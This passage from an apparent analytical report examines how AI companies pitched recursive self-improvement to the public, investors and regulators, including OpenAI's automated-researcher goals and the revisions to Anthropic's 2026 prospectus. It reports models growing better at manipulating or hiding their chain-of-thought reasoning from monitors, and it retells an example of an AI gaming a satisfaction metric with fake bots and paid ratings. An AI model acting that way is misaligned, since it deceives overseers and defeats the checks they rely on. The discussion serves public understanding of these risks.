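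Google DeepMind presented all this as efficiency, and gave no warning about the system having helped to train the models it runs on. Reporters liked that part best, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* introduced it with the words "perhaps most impressively". Google Cloud later repeated the figures when it offered AlphaEvolve to business customers, and described a cycle that "repeats recursively". The savings are worth a lot of money because Google's data centres are so large, but they are only a very slight sign of runaway improvement, and the company didn't claim otherwise.

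Mark Zuckerberg made a stronger claim with less evidence in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025. He wrote that over the last few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and said superintelligence was "now in sight". He named no system and gave no measurement, so a reader can't tell whether he meant something like AlphaEvolve, engineers using AI to write code, or something new. The rest of the letter is mostly about personal assistants that would help people create things, have adventures and become better friends.

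Zuckerberg did write that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it chose to open source, or let anyone download. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might release less of its technology. That would change Meta's behaviour, but it concerns who gets the models, and Zuckerberg proposed no limit on systems that improve themselves. The letter also had an audience beyond researchers, since it appeared hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call, as Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* noted.

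### OpenAI sets two dates

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Pachocki said OpenAI was planning for AI "research interns" by September 2026 and a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was similarly cautious, saying "We have set goals and missed them miserably before," according to a transcript of the broadcast (OpenAI, 2025). In a post the next day, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Altman added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote, but he thought the public should know about it because the potential impact was so great.

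OpenAI had just finished restructuring when it made the announcement. A nonprofit foundation now controlled a public benefit corporation, a business with a legally stated mission, and owned about 26% of it. Altman said the corporation could attract the money OpenAI needed for its data centres, for which it had taken on obligations of about $1.4 trillion over many years. He said OpenAI would need much more computing than that if Pachocki's research worked out and people wanted the resulting services. The research goal had become part of the case for the spending. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that AI able to do research to improve itself had long been "the holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

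The broadcast was partly salesmanship, but Pachocki spent about six minutes on safety after little more than a minute on the two targets, according to the timings in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a viewer's notes on the forum LessWrong. He said that nobody had solved the problem of giving an AI good values. When a viewer later asked about working with other laboratories, a speaker replied that the whole world might one day want to study recursive self-improvement together before anyone reached it. Unlike in 2023, OpenAI now raised this possible joint pause alongside a date for the technology that might make it necessary.

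A few weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told a newspaper that by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, humanity would have to decide whether to take "the ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves, as Landymore reported for Futurism. Kaplan considered this the gravest decision people would face. OpenAI, by contrast, had scheduled something close to it as a research milestone, and its date of March 2028 falls inside Kaplan's range.

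The two men may have been describing slightly different things. OpenAI has since written that its automated researcher should work under human supervision, whereas Kaplan was talking about handing the process over. He also wasn't announcing that Anthropic would stay out of it. In May 2026 his colleague Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Anthropic reported "early signs" of AI helping to build itself. It had reported the beginnings of the same process in 2023. Anthropic's warning was therefore there from the start and became more specific, rather than replacing an earlier pitch.

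### Who decides what an intern is

Altman hedged when asked in the livestream when AGI would arrive. He said the term had become overloaded, and that OpenAI would rather build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Pachocki partly clarified this by saying that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI's descriptions of the system have varied since.

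| Source | Intern, due September 2026 | Researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki in the livestream, October 2025 | Speeds up OpenAI's researchers meaningfully by using a lot of computing | Carries out larger research projects autonomously |
| Altman's post the next day | Runs on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors | A "true" automated AI researcher |
| *Built for broad benefit* | Not covered in its statement of the goal | AI does "a significant fraction" of the research, in tandem with staff |
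| OpenAI's account of September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment |

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had met the intern goal, "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The definition also appeared in the same post as the result. It is based on whether the system can do certain tasks, whereas Pachocki's 2025 description was based on whether the system made researchers meaningfully faster. The newer definition is probably easier to meet, since an assistant can complete plenty of tasks without speeding up the whole laboratory.

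OpenAI published a lot of data on how heavily its researchers use AI agents, but it didn't publish a list of test tasks or a pass mark for the intern. The definition mentions tasks of a few days, but the post's text gives results only for tasks of up to eight hours. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Some people worry about AI checking AI, and OpenAI already does this for its own progress reports by using an AI system to classify whether the agents succeeded.

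In OpenAI's defence, it disclosed the awkward figures itself and cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as the usage numbers. It also wrote that many people inside the company had the impression that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, which is closer to the 2025 test, although still not a measurement. Gear Live thought the figures were probably accurate and proposed that outsiders could better judge the effect by whether OpenAI starts releasing better models faster than before. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reasonably pointed out that OpenAI had automated more of the work of carrying out research, while people still chose what to study. On that reading, the intern is a real advance in AI doing research under direction, but is little evidence of whether the March 2028 goal is close.

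### Pachocki's essay of the same day

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on the day OpenAI declared its intern a success. He wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and that he was concerned no one was prepared for the consequences. He described AI as "grown more than designed". Engineers repeat a simple training step an enormous number of times, which produces a system whose overall behaviour they can't fully explain. They can't assume that it holds human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would.

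His most specific worry was about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is one of the main ways to check an automated researcher. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention. In the 2025 livestream, Pachocki had described this monitoring as promising but somewhat fragile. Ten months later, with OpenAI closer to building an automated researcher, he reported that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down.

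Pachocki nevertheless gave the need for defences against other people's AI as a reason to keep training smarter models quickly. Kahn called this circular, because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. That criticism is a little too strong, because the argument is sound if rivals will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does, though it is much weaker if everyone slows down together. Pachocki seems to accept this, since he also wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI had itself paused some training that summer after a security incident.

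But in the meantime, he wrote, OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". It could make its models better at mathematics, for example, but had given that a lower priority because RSI and automated alignment research seemed more urgent. He stressed that he didn't think greatly accelerating the field was the right choice for researchers collectively. Earlier in the essay, he described a similar decision from around 2017, when OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned because it thought it could not otherwise stay at the frontier and influence how AGI turned out.

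## Pitches to private investors and remarks to shareholders

Pachocki argued that OpenAI had to pursue self-improvement to stay at the frontier. Anthropic had made a similar argument to investors in early 2023, in a pitch deck that leaked. TechCrunch, which obtained the slides, reported on 6 April that Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. The company wanted to build a model ten times more capable than the best AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over eighteen months. It described the model as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". Anthropic also told investors it believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

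The company soon secured much of the money. Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Google had already invested $300 million late the previous year.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against the race to build self-improving AI, treats the self-teaching line as evidence that Anthropic was working towards recursive self-improvement all along while publicly warning about it (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*). The timing does look bad, because Anthropic had published its warning about feedback loops only four weeks before the story. But TechCrunch connected the phrase with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic had described on its website and publicly cited as an early sign of the loop, so the self-teaching was already public.

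The claim about catching up is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. The company wrote publicly that it might prefer the transition to powerful AI to take centuries, but it told investors that the race could be settled within about three years.

All of this is based on a few lines that a reporter chose from a longer presentation. Anthropic may have covered safety in other slides or discussed it at length in the meetings, so the lack of a warning in the published lines is weak evidence that investors weren't given one.

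### How a lead could widen

The economic argument is that a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to build its first generation, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. A rival with the same methods starts six months later. In month 18, the leader finishes its second generation and the rival finishes its first. The leader finishes its fifth shortly after month 23, before the rival finishes its second.

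The rival stays exactly six months behind, but the leader gets more and more done in six months. An investor who concludes that nobody can catch up also has to believe that a temporary lead lets a company take something permanent, such as most of the customers, whose money then buys most of the chips.

Copying would weaken this argument the most, because a rival that copies the leader doesn't have to repeat every step. It can train its model on the answers of the leader's model, read the leader's papers or hire the leader's staff. Anthropic seems to worry about this. Salvaggio reports that when METR assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, the company redacted the most useful evidence, supposedly because it might help other companies develop similar techniques.

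Computing power is another limit. Suppose seven of the original twelve months are spent waiting for chips to finish experiments and training runs, and five are spent on people thinking and writing code. An AI that did the human work instantly would still need seven months per generation. Unless it also found compute multipliers or its owner bought more chips, later models would take just as long, and a rival six months behind would stay less than one generation behind.

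The halving is also an assumption. If the gains shrink with each round, as in one of Chalmers's examples, both laboratories' progress levels off and the slower one reaches about the same level six months later.

The evidence for the claim is mixed so far. Meta fell behind in 2025 and planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026 as it tried to catch up (Goldman, 2026, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*). In July 2026 an analyst at Barclays still placed Meta's newest model at the lower end of the range for intelligence. But Anthropic itself came from behind. Investors valued it at nearly $5 billion in May 2023 and at $965 billion three years later, when its valuation passed OpenAI's (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*). Valuation doesn't measure model quality, though, and the "subsequent cycles" in Anthropic's prediction have barely begun.

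### Recursive's pitch

In January 2026 Richard Socher, chief executive of the search company You.com, told people at Davos about a new start-up. "AI is code, and AI can code," he said, and closing that loop correctly could automate the scientific method, as quoted in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. The start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, announced itself in May with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026).

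Recursive's goal is full recursive self-improvement, or very close to it. In its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company called self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence". Socher told TechCrunch that the whole process of generating, implementing and validating research ideas would be automatic. GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm, led the funding with Greycroft. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes the first target as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI before turning to medicine, batteries and fusion.

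Two of Recursive's backers, Nvidia and AMD, sell the AI chips that such a company needs. In July Recursive signed a multi-year agreement to run its research on Amazon's cloud for $410 million, nearly two-thirds of what it had raised. In Amazon's (2026) announcement, an executive at the cloud business said that self-improving AI "creates a compounding demand for compute". Socher also made the argument about a widening lead, saying that as the research loops ran autonomously, "that advantage will compound."

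Socher cited as evidence the records that Recursive's system had set on three public benchmarks. One is the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, NanoChat, also involves a small model. These are real results in automated research, but on problems that can be scored automatically. Socher himself distinguishes genuinely self-improving systems from short optimization runs on NanoChat, according to the summary of his talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). By that standard, the records are encouraging but don't show that Recursive's system is genuinely self-improving.

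The investors mention safety without saying what might go wrong. GV praises the founders' "commitment to safety", and DCVC, another backer, promises human flourishing "while at the same time prioritizing safety" in its short profile, *Recursive Superintelligence*. Jeff Clune, a co-founder, discusses the dangers in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* and says he has lost sleep over the question many times. He thinks that the benefits outweigh the risks, that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, and that similar methods can find and fix weaknesses in models. He also warns that open-ended algorithms, the kind Recursive is using, are creative and "can surprise us".

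### Socher's three reasons not to expect a catastrophe

Socher was more dismissive at a conference on 7 December 2026, where he complained of "very creative sci-fi scenarios that are sometimes now disguised as research". *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out the three reasons he gave for thinking the fear overblown. Clune had co-authored a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, so the company's own founders disagree about the danger.

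Socher said that even a factory of robots that build robots depends on a supply chain, and that a self-improving AI depends on computing power. He added that people at Recursive define the rewards and the environments in which the AI improves. The point about supplies is a good answer to stories in which robots overrun the world in a week, but a program can do serious damage using computers that already exist. Socher conceded that an AI asked to hack will keep getting better at it, which he called "a major issue". His assurance about control is also hard to reconcile with GV's description of a system that will write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. If the system chooses the tests, people control less of the process than he suggested.

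As further reassurance, Recursive released Flint, a coding model that people can download and run on a laptop. Outsiders can inspect Flint, but not the research system where the self-improvement happens.

His second reason was capitalism. He said a company that spends billions on an AI and finds it "fundamentally misaligned" will turn it off. An example Socher had just given makes this less reassuring. If someone tells an AI to raise customer satisfaction, he said, the quickest way is to create a million bots that call the service line and give it five out of five. When told that the ratings must come from real customers, the AI offered $1,000 gift certificates for top marks. A company notices the gift certificates because it pays for them, but it may not notice the bots for some time because its satisfaction scores have risen. If the AI harms other people while raising profits, the company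 has a financial reason to leave it running. Lichtenberg adds that the argument assumes somebody can turn the AI off. Market discipline works best on faults that are visible and survivable, but safety researchers worry mostly about faults that are hidden or not survivable.

Socher's last reason was that a pause would be "self-serving" for the companies in the lead, since nobody could overtake them if they all slowed equally. He also expected other countries to keep going until they were ahead. This may be a decent argument against a pause, but it gives no reason to think that racing is safe. It also conflicts with his sales pitch. If the leader's advantage compounds, a pause helps the companies behind. In the example of the two laboratories, a freeze in month 18 leaves the rival one generation behind, while a freeze five months later leaves it three behind. The leader would gain from a pause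 only if its lead were otherwise going to shrink, for instance because rivals were copying it.

### Start-ups with smaller promises

Other young companies in the field promised less. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes Adaption, founded by Sara Hooker, formerly of Cohere and Google. Adaption launched AutoScientist, a tool whose agents make incremental improvements to model training. The company aims to make it easier for customers to train large models.

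Disarray's founder, Doris Xin, attracted interest when her agent won 28 medals in a Kaggle competition, evidence similar to what H2O.ai had offered in 2017. She claimed that "given infinite compute and infinite time horizon, we are already there." But no company has infinite compute, and she described the remaining work as mostly ordinary engineering, with reliability as the main challenge. Neither Xin nor Adaption's founder is reported to have warned about loss of control. Their companies' descriptions resemble the AutoML marketing of the previous decade more than Recursive's plan for superintelligence, so they also had less to warn about.

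### What executives told shareholders

Publicly traded companies hold a quarterly call for shareholders, where executives give prepared remarks and bank analysts ask questions. US law largely protects forecasts made with suitable cautions, but not false statements about what has already happened.

In October 2024 Sundar Pichai told Alphabet's shareholders that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. McKenna (2024) explained that critics had accused technology companies of spending huge sums on AI without reporting any gain in productivity, and Pichai could now report one. In his *Q1 2026 earnings call* remarks in April 2026, he described engineers "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces" and building faster as a result, although task forces that engineers orchestrate are not fully autonomous. In his *Q2 2026 earnings call* remarks in July, he said that a team working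 on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year job in three months. This was a forecast about one team he had picked as an example, and the job was refactoring, which means reorganising existing code without changing what it does.

Pichai was more careful about self-improvement in a 2026 podcast interview, where he said that RSI as people describe it "would have a lot of implications, but we aren't quite there yet". His remarks to shareholders that April and July presented faster engineering only as good news. He did mention AI risk in the form of cyberattacks, which he said were driving strong demand for Google's security products. Google publishes these remarks without the analysts' questions, so they don't show whether anyone asked about the danger of self-improving AI.

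On Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, Mark Zuckerberg repeated the claim from that morning's letter that the company's AI systems had begun improving themselves. He had not explained the claim in the letter, but on the call he gave an example. Teams had adapted Meta's Llama 4 model to build autonomous agents that helped to improve Facebook's algorithm, the software that chooses what people see. He said this was happening "in low volume", and he wasn't sure it had contributed much to earnings. If this is what he meant in the letter, Llama 4 was helping to improve a different AI system, not designing its own successor.

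A Morgan Stanley analyst asked about the technical obstacles to superintelligence, and Zuckerberg replied that self-improvement was "a very important area of research". He reasoned that a system meant to be smarter than people can't learn only from people, so it has to be able to improve itself. He expected this to affect products, the running of the company and society, but didn't mention any danger. Safety came up later, when a JPMorgan analyst asked about open source. Zuckerberg said that real superintelligence would bring "a whole different set of safety concerns", referred listeners to his letter and moved on.

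None of the seven analysts asked whether self-improving AI might be dangerous. They asked about spending, returns, staff, smart glasses and the dilution of their clients' shares. The operator had limited them to one question each, and their job is to estimate profits, so their silence is better evidence of the call's purpose than of their beliefs. Meta's shares rose 10%, but Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) gives strong results as a reason, and there is no way to isolate the effect of the talk about superintelligence.

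Zuckerberg kept citing the prospect of rapid progress to justify spending. That autumn he said Meta was "aggressively front-loading" computing capacity in case milestones arrived early, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. On the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, Susan Li, the finance chief, said that agents were testing changes to Meta's ranking systems and that more of their changes had launched in the first half of the year. She presented this as a way to make engineers more productive. Again, none of the first six analysts to speak asked about danger.

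One of them, Justin Post of Bank of America, did ask what lasting competitive advantages Meta's AI laboratory was building. Zuckerberg talked about learning from how customers use the products, Meta's skill at reaching billions of people, and running a research team "with low drama". He did not argue that a good model helps to build a better one. Meta was still trying to catch up, so it had little reason to tell shareholders that the leader's advantage would keep growing.

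## Anthropic's stock-market prospectus of 2026

Unlike Meta, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a good model helps its owner build a better one. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Over the next three weeks it amended the document three times and began a roadshow, a series of presentations to investors before the sale. Investors heard that AI able to build AI would give Anthropic an edge over its rivals, and they could also read that the company's research might speed up without anyone there noticing in time.

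### What the law requires

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under the Securities Act of 1933. The prospectus makes up most of the registration. In it, the company describes its business, finances, managers and owners, and any trends its managers know about that are reasonably likely to affect results. It also has to disclose the material risks of buying the shares, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably think important.

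Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice on its cover that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that telling anyone otherwise is a crime. SEC staff read the drafts and send questions, but much of the pressure to be accurate comes from the people who buy the shares. Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets them sue if the registration, when it took effect, contained a false statement of material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. The directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

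Lawyers write risk factors broadly because of this liability, but a broad warning can also mislead. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over filings that described a data-security failure as a possibility when Google had already discovered one. A company runs the same kind of risk if it writes "we may fail to notice" after it has already failed to notice.

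A 1995 law protects forecasts that companies make on quarterly calls, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it. Anthropic therefore had to rely on an older rule, developed by judges, that a forecast isn't misleading if specific warnings accompany it. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an honest opinion that proves wrong is not a false statement, but investors can still sue if the company misled them by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis.

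A company that tells investors about the benefits of self-improving AI thus has a reason to describe the dangers too, because the warnings give its forecasts legal protection. So the exact wording of Anthropic's warnings, and the changes it made to them, are more informative than their presence.

### Self-improvement as a business plan

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading published two days after the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that the company claimed it would lose to its rivals otherwise. If he is right, shareholders face two risks. AI research could speed up until Anthropic can't control it, or it could speed up too little and Anthropic could fall behind. The risk of falling behind gives shareholders a reason to want the loop closed sooner,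 even though the risk of losing control gives everyone a reason to want it closed carefully.

Anthropic had made a similar claim to private investors in 2023, when it predicted that the companies with the best models would soon be too far ahead to catch. The prospectus was public, and buyers of the shares could sue over the claim.

Anthropic had already published some of the supporting evidence in a June essay, which reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Fortune noted that, according to the same essay, engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Neither number measures how fast the models improve. Engineers with an AI assistant may write longer programs or try ideas that weren't worth the effort before, so progress could have sped up much less than code output did.

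Anthropic gave a more concrete example in its roadshow video. Willison found no official transcript, so he transcribed the video with software and posted extracts. In the part on computing, which featured the co-founder Tom Brown, Anthropic said that it trains and runs Claude on four families of chips, and that adding a new one used to take dozens of engineers several months. When the company began using AMD's chips in 2026, it used its Mythos model to get Claude running on them, which took three days with "basically no human intervention". Claude adapted or wrote almost all of the kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip.

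That is an impressive saving, but this kind of job suits AI unusually well. People set the goal, and a program can check the result by comparing the model's answers on the new and old chips. Claude was also getting an existing model to run on different hardware, a much more limited task than designing its own successor.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of it went on research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went on serving customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the cost of extra short-term computing then turned a second-quarter profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Anthropic had also committed to spend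 $895.4 billion on computing, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. With commitments of that size, a method that gets twice as much out of each chip is worth a great deal of money.

### How compute multipliers combine

Anthropic calls such methods compute multipliers, and the video included a worked example. Suppose that a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of computing to train. With a 4x multiplier, the company can train the same model with 25 units, since 100 ÷ 4 = 25. Or it can spend all 100 units on a more intelligent model that would previously have required 400. Anthropic's measure of its resources is total effective compute:

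effective compute = physical compute × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × …

Each m is one multiplier. If researchers find a 2x multiplier that works independently of the 4x one, the combined multiplier is 4 × 2 = 8.

| Multipliers in use | Units needed for the original model | What 100 units can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | The work of 100 |
| 4x | 25 | The work of 400 |
| 4x and 2x | 12.5 | The work of 800 |
| 4x, 2x and 1.5x | 8.3 | The work of 1,200 |

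Anthropic told investors that multipliers "stack", and that this gives it an advantage that is "hard to replicate". The arithmetic supports the first claim better than the second. If two laboratories each have 100 physical units, the 2x discovery adds 100 effective units for the one with no other multiplier and 400 for the one that already has the 4x multiplier. But if both make the discovery, the leader goes from 400 to 800 effective units and the rival from 100 to 200, so the leader still has four times as many. To increase that ratio, the leader has to find multipliers faster than its rival or keep them secret.

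Two multipliers can also overlap. Suppose a training run wastes 80 of its 100 units on text that teaches the model nothing. One method skips nearly all of that text and cuts the run to 25 units, a 4x multiplier. Another method, used alone, skips less of the same text and cuts the run to 50 units, a 2x multiplier. Only 5 wasted units are left after the first method, so the two together can cut the run to 20 units at best, a 5x multiplier instead of 8x.

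Anthropic expected that as it approached recursive self-improvement, Claude would find multipliers by itself and their number would grow "faster and faster". Suppose that researchers now find four 1.5x multipliers a year, which together multiply effective compute by about 5 (1.5⁴). If Claude's help doubled that to eight a year, effective compute would grow about 26-fold (1.5⁸), the square of the earlier gain. This is very attractive to an investor, but a safety team would have a year to prepare for a 26-fold increase instead of a fivefold one. The calculation assumes that multipliers don't get smaller or harder to find, which they may well do, and that Anthropic has enough spare chips to test them all.

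The 4x figure was an illustration, not a result. In the passages Willison published, Anthropic didn't say how many multipliers it had found, how large they were, or when Claude would start finding them on its own. Buyers can sue over false statements in a roadshow too, under section 12 of the 1933 Act, but a forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong, and the company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

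In the video, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he hoped for "an age of miracles" and also spoke of managing the technology's risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). But Anthropic added no caution to its prediction that Claude would discover multipliers by itself, the part of the pitch closest to the danger it had described in June.

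### Three versions of one warning

Under SEC rules, a company that has filed confidential drafts must make its filing public at least 15 days before a roadshow, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*, reported the launch on 10 November, exactly 15 days after the public filing. In that time Anthropic rewrote its warning about self-improvement twice, first in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, and again in a second amendment on the day the roadshow began. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the wording of all three versions.

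| | 26 October | 2 November | 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that research has sped up | Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards | It has "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | Same admission |
| The threshold in its safety policy | No warning that it was close | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it, though it has designated no current model as exceeding it | "We have met this threshold", judging by future models and the overall rate of progress; the line about current models is gone |

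In the first row, Anthropic changed a statement about what could happen into one about what had happened. The Alphabet ruling gives companies good reason to make that kind of correction. In October an investor could have read the sentence as a legal precaution, but a week later Anthropic admitted that its own research had already accelerated once without the company noticing at the time.

Anthropic said this is easy to miss because much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Suppose a team finds a better training method in March, uses it to train a model in May and tests that model in July. Test scores in April still reflect the methods of the previous winter. If research is speeding up, the scores will understate the change until the new models are tested.

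The Chinese technology site IT之家 translated more of the 2 November text in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement is close at hand"). In that passage, Anthropic warned that AI-assisted research could raise its models' abilities faster than it could develop, test and introduce safeguards for them. IT之家 also reported that some models had leapt in ability without the team noticing. This goes further than the filing, where Anthropic said it had failed to notice a change in the speed of its research.

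The headlines also slightly overstated the prospectus. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) refers to a threshold for recursive self-improvement (RSI), but the threshold concerns AI help doubling the pace at which AI improves. A company could reach it while people still chose every project and approved every model. Full recursive self-improvement would be a much bigger step.

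Anthropic changed its wording from "imminently" to "met" in the eight days between the two amendments. In a safety report dated 9 November, during that interval, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, this judgement is compatible with the second amendment, because the report is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

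It isn't clear why Anthropic revised the passage so quickly. The company may have looked at new data, its lawyers may have worried about the October wording, or SEC staff may have asked about it. The SEC publishes its correspondence with a company no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so any correspondence with Anthropic won't be published before mid-December.

### Candid disclosure or an advertisement

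A sceptic can read the threshold announcement as a boast, especially since Anthropic told investors on the same day that faster AI research would increase its advantage. IT之家 raised this objection to the earlier version, noting that a prospectus promotes a company as well as disclosing its risks. The June warning had attracted the same suspicion. Anthropic published it three days after confidentially filing a draft registration, and the Miami Herald thought the timing complicated "a clean reading".

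The admission in the first row, that Anthropic had failed to notice its own research accelerating, is harder to explain as advertising, since few people would buy shares because of it. Anthropic also did not seem eager to publicise the threshold decision. When Zinner looked on 12 November, he found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its safety policy page. If Anthropic were using danger to sell shares, it would presumably have described the danger somewhere more prominent than the risk factors of a second amendment.

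Mowshowitz mainly complained that the October version understated the danger. He thought that Anthropic mentioned human extinction only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. His criticism counts against the idea that Anthropic was trying to sell shares by frightening people, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was candid, because a company can also mislead investors by playing down a risk. The November amendments addressed some of his criticism by replacing general language with an admission and a decision.

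The law makes the threshold sentence hard to interpret. If Anthropic believed that it had met the threshold, investors would want to know, and leaving that out might have exposed the company to lawsuits. An honest company would therefore have had to publish the sentence whether or not it was flattering. A company that invented the claim to excite investors would also risk a lawsuit, but a weak one, because the claim is largely an opinion about models that don't exist yet. An investor who sued would have to show that Anthropic didn't hold the opinion or had concealed something important about its basis.

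Buyers could examine little of that basis. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. According to Zinner, METR, which had seen some of the company's confidential evidence, listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the things Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers. That may be true, and it fits the point about multipliers, which are worth more to the company if rivals don't know them. Without the information, shareholders have to take the warning's most important judgement on trust.

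The passages probably served different purposes. The admission about missed acceleration looks like disclosure that the law encouraged, while the account of multipliers in the video was a sales pitch. The threshold sentence could serve either purpose, and its wording alone doesn't show which Anthropic intended.

None of this deterred buyers. In its *S-1/A-2*, the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's part of the sale was worth about $79 billion before costs. The price doesn't show whether investors liked the prospect of self-improving AI or ignored it and bought the shares for the revenue growth.

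### What Anthropic bound itself to

The 2 November amendment contained one statement about restraint. IT之家 reported that Anthropic did not expect to have Claude safely design and develop frontier models on its own, without effective human supervision and understanding, even if that became technically possible. Anthropic was therefore considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control of the work.

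This is more specific than most of what companies had told investors about self-improvement, but it is not a promise, because Anthropic described only an expectation and a policy change under consideration. Buyers could sue if the company was not considering the change when the registration took effect, but they would have a much weaker case if it considered the change and decided against it. In the 10 November amendment, Anthropic also left open what would follow from meeting the threshold, writing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and planned further reports. Mowshowitz understood the original filing to mean that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

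The new shareholders can't do much to change this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company owned by the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of the board, though Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Shareholders who want Anthropic to automate its research faster, or to stop automating it, will have to persuade the founders or the trust. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, and the registration took effect the next day.

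## Testimony and proposals to governments

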